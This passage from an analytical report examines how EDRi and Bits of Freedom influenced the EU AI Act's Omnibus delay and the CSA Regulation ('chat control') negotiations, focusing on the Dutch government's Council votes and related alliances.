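The AI omnibus's biggest effect is to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include policing, migration, employment and benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, which helped draft the 2023 statement, calls the delay the most consequential change.

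The delay could matter for longer than sixteen months, because most high-risk systems already in use on the starting date are exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes their design. A later date therefore exempts more systems. The delay also postpones the impact assessments in Article 27, the coalition's best result, so nobody has a general duty to carry them out yet.

There was a practical case for waiting, because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standards had only just appeared according to an October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to the coalition. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk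 systems and that the Omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time.

The letter's more specific complaints had mixed results:

- **The public register.** The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they had rated as not high-risk themselves. The final law keeps the requirement, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Parliament and the Council had both restored the register before the letter, so the letter itself can't take the credit. Access Now had campaigned on this point separately.
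- **Fundamental rights bodies.** Under the Act, bodies such as equality authorities now have to request documents through the market regulator instead of going straight to the company or public body. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
- **Medical AI.** The signatories feared that Parliament's changes would weaken protection for patients. The final law moves only machinery out of the Act's main regime and leaves medical devices in it. However, the Commission can switch off individual duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

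The Omnibus also added a protection to the Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can readily produce such content and lack reasonable safeguards.

EDRi's overall judgement was still harsh. *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the Commission should never have proposed the law and that it will encourage more industry lobbying. EDRi singles out Access Now, Amnesty, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch for their contributions to this analysis, but not Bits of Freedom, which may still have helped through the AI working group.

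### The Dutch side

The 2021 statement also listed demands for national governments. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* marks nine of the 115 signatories as Dutch. They included Bits of Freedom, Vrijschrift, the police-accountability group Controle Alt Delete, the Racism and Technology Center and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists.

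The coalition wanted national regulators to have enough staff to enforce the Act, and considered the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 full-time posts per country clearly insufficient. It also wanted public-interest organisations to be able to file complaints that would trigger an investigation. Article 85 of the final Act lets any person or organisation complain, but it only requires regulators to take complaints into account.

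The Netherlands also provided one of the strongest examples of what can go wrong. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, pushing many into serious debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That October, Amnesty published *Xenophobic Machines*, a report on the algorithm that helped select applications for extra checks. The algorithm had treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

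Amnesty called on the Dutch government to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in such risk scores, and to require a human rights assessment before public bodies use an algorithm. A month later the joint statement asked for a similar assessment across the EU. The scandal supported that argument because the harm came from both the software and what officials did with its results, and a developer's own checks could easily miss the latter. In spring 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives also backed compulsory assessments.

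The final Act also lets police use live biometric identification only where national law allows it, and countries may set stricter rules than the EU's. Bits of Freedom can therefore still seek a Dutch ban, even though the coalition failed to get one at EU level. As soon as the Act became law, EDRi called for national bans on unacceptably risky AI.

The Act would now treat an AI system like the tax authority's as high-risk, and the authority would have to assess its effect on people's rights before using it. But that duty starts only in December 2027, and public bodies have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply.

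## Does work in the Netherlands change what happens in Brussels?

Bits of Freedom can also try to influence an EU law by pressing the Dutch government before it votes in the Council, a route that EDRi's office lacks. The best test of this is the CSA Regulation, a proposed EU law against online child sexual abuse that opponents call "chat control".

### The scanning proposal

The Commission proposed the regulation in May 2022. It would have let authorities order services such as WhatsApp and Signal to search users' messages for known abuse images, new images not yet in any database, and grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Both services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. To search these messages, a provider would need client-side scanning, software on the phone that checks content before the app encrypts it.

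Supporters point first to the scale of the problem. In *Positie Nederland ten aanzien van EU-Verordening ter bestrijding van online seksueel kindermisbruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025), the Dutch justice minister wrote of gigantic numbers of images, some of which circulate long after the physical abuse has stopped. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, argues that matching known images works, protects privacy and is already in use, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Companies are already allowed to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, but not all do so throughout the EU, and a legal duty would cover those that choose not to.

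Critics object that such orders would put everyone's private messages under surveillance, not just those of suspects. The Dutch left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA added in its *Brief aan het kabinet inzake standpunt surveillancewet* (2024) that the police already lack the staff to deal with the reports they get.

The two camps partly overlap. Offlimits, the Dutch expertise centre on online abuse, supports voluntary scanning, and the director of Bits of Freedom sits on its advisory council, according to Bits of Freedom's accounts.

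### How the Dutch position took shape

The Dutch government was not a firm opponent at first. In autumn 2023 the justice minister declined to carry out a critical motion from the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), arguing that it would undermine the Dutch negotiating position. Members replied in published questions that several important partners agreed with the motion (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

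The turning point came a year later, when Hungary, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a new version. On 18 September 2024 Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International wrote a joint letter with Cyberveilig Nederland, which represents cybersecurity companies, and NLdigital, the trade association of the Dutch digital sector. GroenLinks-PvdA cited the joint letter in a letter to the cabinet on 1 October, along with letters from Offlimits and law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius.

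On the same day, the cabinet announced that it would abstain. Bits of Freedom's *Victory! Dutch government does not support EU proposal undermining encryption* (2024) attributes the decision partly to the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, which had warned that scanning software on every phone would create a huge, complex system with access to people's personal data. The AIVD considered the risks to the country's digital resilience too great.

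In November 2024, following a motion by the GroenLinks-PvdA member Barbara Kathmann, the Dutch cabinet promised not to support mandatory scanning of all citizens' private communications. Denmark took over the EU Council presidency on 1 July 2025 and that day circulated a text that restored mandatory scanning for both known and new images, but the Netherlands kept its position.

By November 2025 Denmark had dropped mandatory scanning altogether. Its new text would make voluntary scanning permanent for known images, new images and grooming. Providers would also have to assess the risk of abuse on their services, reduce it where necessary, and report and remove material they found. The Dutch government claimed some credit for a clause stating that nothing in the regulation imposes a duty to scan.

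The Dutch government still planned to abstain. Voluntary scanning had relied on a temporary exception to EU privacy law, which the EU had to reconsider at intervals, and a permanent rule would end those reviews. But the government did not want to vote against the text either. The state secretary for justice explained in Tweede Kamer's *EU-verordening ter bestrijding van online seksueel kindermisbruik* (2025) that it would be odd to oppose what companies already did, and that the text had other parts worth keeping, such as an EU centre against child abuse.

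Kathmann wanted the Netherlands to vote against the text because she thought a clear Dutch "no" could unite the critics. She said her party was looking mainly at the AIVD's concerns, which the new text had not resolved. The state secretary answered that these concerns were about client-side scanning, and that voluntary scanning need not work that way. Her motion passed on 25 November with the support of ten parties, from the Socialist Party on the left to the PVV on the far right. The next day the Netherlands declined to support the text, but the other governments had enough votes to adopt it as the Council's position.

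Bits of Freedom thought the House had made a mistake. Its *Profit* (2025) said the text was not "good enough" but was the best starting position the Council had produced in years, and that the Netherlands should have supported it. Most of the House had sided with the AIVD, whose concerns conflicted with the organisation's view. GroenLinks-PvdA, which had used the joint letter a year earlier, wrote the motion.

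### What the Dutch vote was worth

An abstention helps a blocking minority as much as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the required majority. A blocking minority must represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and the Netherlands has about 4% (18 million of 450 million people).

The House members who questioned the minister in 2023 named Germany, Austria, Poland, Portugal and Sweden as states with serious objections. Germany has nearly 19% of the EU's population, Poland has 8%, and the other three have about 2% each. Together they have roughly 33%, which is not enough to block a law. Adding the Netherlands brings the group to about 37%.

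The Dutch vote would therefore have been decisive for that group of six, as would the Polish vote. Even losing Portugal or Sweden would have brought the group down to about 35%. This calculation is only an illustration, because an objection in 2023 was not yet a vote and the group changed over the next two years. With one more mid-sized country, the group could have managed without the Dutch, but hardly without Germany, since the other five have less than 20% between them.

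In October 2024 Bits of Freedom thought it highly likely that the Dutch abstention would keep the blocking minority intact. A year later, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) called the removal of mandatory scanning a big step towards the Dutch position. Both are consistent with Dutch influence, but neither shows that Denmark changed its text because of the Dutch position. The final vote shows the limits of that influence, because Dutch opposition did not stop the text once Denmark had satisfied enough of the other objectors.

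### Who else pushed

Germany's position explains more of the outcome than the Dutch one. In October 2025, between the two Danish texts, the German government ruled out scanning messages without grounds for suspicion. EDRi's German member Digitale Gesellschaft and the campaign "Chatkontrolle Stoppen" had collected more than 363,000 signatures within days. This was also pressure on a national government, so it supports the idea that campaigns can influence EU decisions through national governments, but more so in Berlin than in The Hague.

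A second explanation, probably the stronger one in the Netherlands, is the influence of technical experts. A minister can dismiss a privacy organisation as predictable, but will find it harder to ignore a warning from the government's own intelligence service, the AIVD. The two explanations partly overlap, since Bits of Freedom used the AIVD's analysis in its own campaign.

The technology industry also wanted mandatory scanning removed. CCIA's *Protecting Children Online* (2025), a statement from a trade association for technology companies, attributes Denmark's new text to "strong pushback" from civil society and the digital sector. This is useful support from outside the network, although CCIA was also crediting its own industry. Reuters described the result as a victory for Google, Meta and other US companies as well as for anti-surveillance activists, and as part of a wider pushback,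 led by Donald Trump, against regulation.

A different vote in the Council would not have decided the outcome on its own. The law also needs Parliament's agreement, and Parliament had rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023.

### Two accounts of one result

Bits of Freedom attributes the outcome to its work in the Netherlands. It says it met the government regularly to make sure that the Netherlands "would keep voting against these draconian measures", and that "it paid off". It gives no dates for these meetings and doesn't mention EDRi, Germany or the AIVD. It had earlier said that the Netherlands had always abstained, though abstaining has the same effect on the result as voting against. It also leaves out that the Netherlands opposed the text that Bits of Freedom now celebrates as "a landmark victory for privacy".

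EDRi calls its network's influence on the Council text "evident". It cites the German petition, an open letter by its Portuguese member D3 and its own emails to members of the European Parliament, which took advantage of the attention drawn by the independent campaign fightchatcontrol.eu. EDRi doesn't mention Bits of Freedom or the Netherlands in this passage.

EDRi also describes the result in two ways. In its annual report, it wrote that the Council's position is "generally considered the least bad possible". In an earlier review of the year, EDRi (2026) wrote that the position was in line with its demands to protect encryption and rule out mass surveillance. The annual report is more accurate, because the text still allows companies to scan the unencrypted messages of people who are not suspected of anything.

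Most likely, both organisations contributed to a result neither could have achieved alone. The best evidence of Bits of Freedom's contribution is the joint letter of 2024, because a party that later limited the government's options had cited it. The meetings may have mattered more, but the only evidence for that is the organisation's own account.

### The file in December 2026

The victory is not yet secure. The temporary rules on voluntary scanning lapsed in spring 2026 after Parliament refused to extend them. That summer, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to get them passed, and they now apply until 3 April 2028. They do not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

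Negotiations on the permanent law have stalled over who may be scanned. Most governments want companies to be free to scan all their users, though they disagree on whether to include new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, citing a leaked German cable, that Ireland, which now holds the presidency, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied having contacted them.

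Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out of the law. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland has now proposed removing the explicit protection for them from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning after all. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reported on 1 December that nearly 600 scientists had also urged governments to drop indiscriminate scanning.

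The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next trilogue is planned for 8 December. Germany is again the country to watch. "Chatkontrolle Stoppen" says that the interior ministry is pushing for voluntary scanning of everyone. It has asked the justice minister to hold the government to its 2025 promise. Governments will have to vote on any final deal, so the Dutch 4% will count again.

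### Other Dutch alliances

Most of Bits of Freedom's other Dutch partnerships have had less to do with Brussels. The most successful recent one concerned Amsterdam's Top400, a list of young people the city monitored closely because it expected them to turn to serious crime. Bits of Freedom campaigned against the list with the documentary maker Nirit Peled, the researcher Fieke Jansen and PILP, which takes human rights cases to court. They held talks with the city and made videos to reach the families affected.

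Amsterdam ended the Top400 in late 2025. Bits of Freedom attributes this to years of pressure, though the talks produced no settlement and the families got no apology. The case is obviously connected to the AI Act's limited ban on predictive policing, but the city dropped the list long after that text was final. Jansen and Peled's work could have been an example in the earlier debate, but the Top400 is not among the demands in either of the two big coalition statements on the Act.

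Bits of Freedom's research on Dutch municipalities has more potential for EU work. The group asked ten municipalities which algorithms they used on residents' personal data, and nine supplied documents late or not at all. Campaigns need this kind of evidence to argue that public bodies should have to register and assess their systems.

In 2025 Bits of Freedom organised a conference on "Resilient Counter-Power" with the Democracy and Media Foundation, one of its funders. More than 50 people and organisations from law, journalism, science, culture and grassroots movements attended. The conference was a response to proposals by parties in the Dutch government for cuts to public broadcasting and NGOs, and restrictions on access to the courts.

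Some Dutch organisations take part in EDRi's work in Brussels without going through Bits of Freedom. Vrijschrift has its own vote in EDRi. The Racism and Technology Center and the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law helped EDRi organise its 2025 Privacy Camp, a conference with more than 370 participants.

### What research says about influence

Political scientists also struggle to assign credit, and some deal with this by studying many laws at once. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver used text analysis to compare what interest groups asked for in Commission consultations on 56 proposals with what they got. She found that success depended on the combined resources and support of everyone on the same side of an issue, rather than on the qualities of any single group. If that holds for digital rights, asking what Bits of Freedom achieved by itself is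 partly the wrong question.

Money also doesn't guarantee influence. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) examined 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business did worse than citizen groups when the two clashed. One reason is that companies were often defending the status quo against a Commission that wanted new rules. With the Digital Omnibus, EDRi is defending existing rules against the Commission, so the finding may be less reassuring for it now.

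The closest case study is of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, an intellectual property treaty that EDRi campaigned against and Parliament rejected in 2012. Dür and Gemma Mateo (2014) concluded that citizen groups beat better-funded business lobbies by turning public opinion against the treaty. None of these studies separates out what EDRi or a national member contributed, and all three predate the DSA and the AI Act.

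Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. EDRi and Bits of Freedom together spent €4.3 million on all their work in 2025, less than 3% of the industry's lobbying spending.

A fair objection to such groups is that few people chose them. Bits of Freedom has about 3,600 regular donors in a country of 18 million, and they do not vote on its positions. Child protection organisations can equally claim to speak for people who have no lobby. Defenders of Bits of Freedom can reply that privacy is a right regardless of how many people campaign for it, and that the group has no power to decide anything. In the Dutch scanning debate, elected members made the decision and in the end rejected the group's advice.
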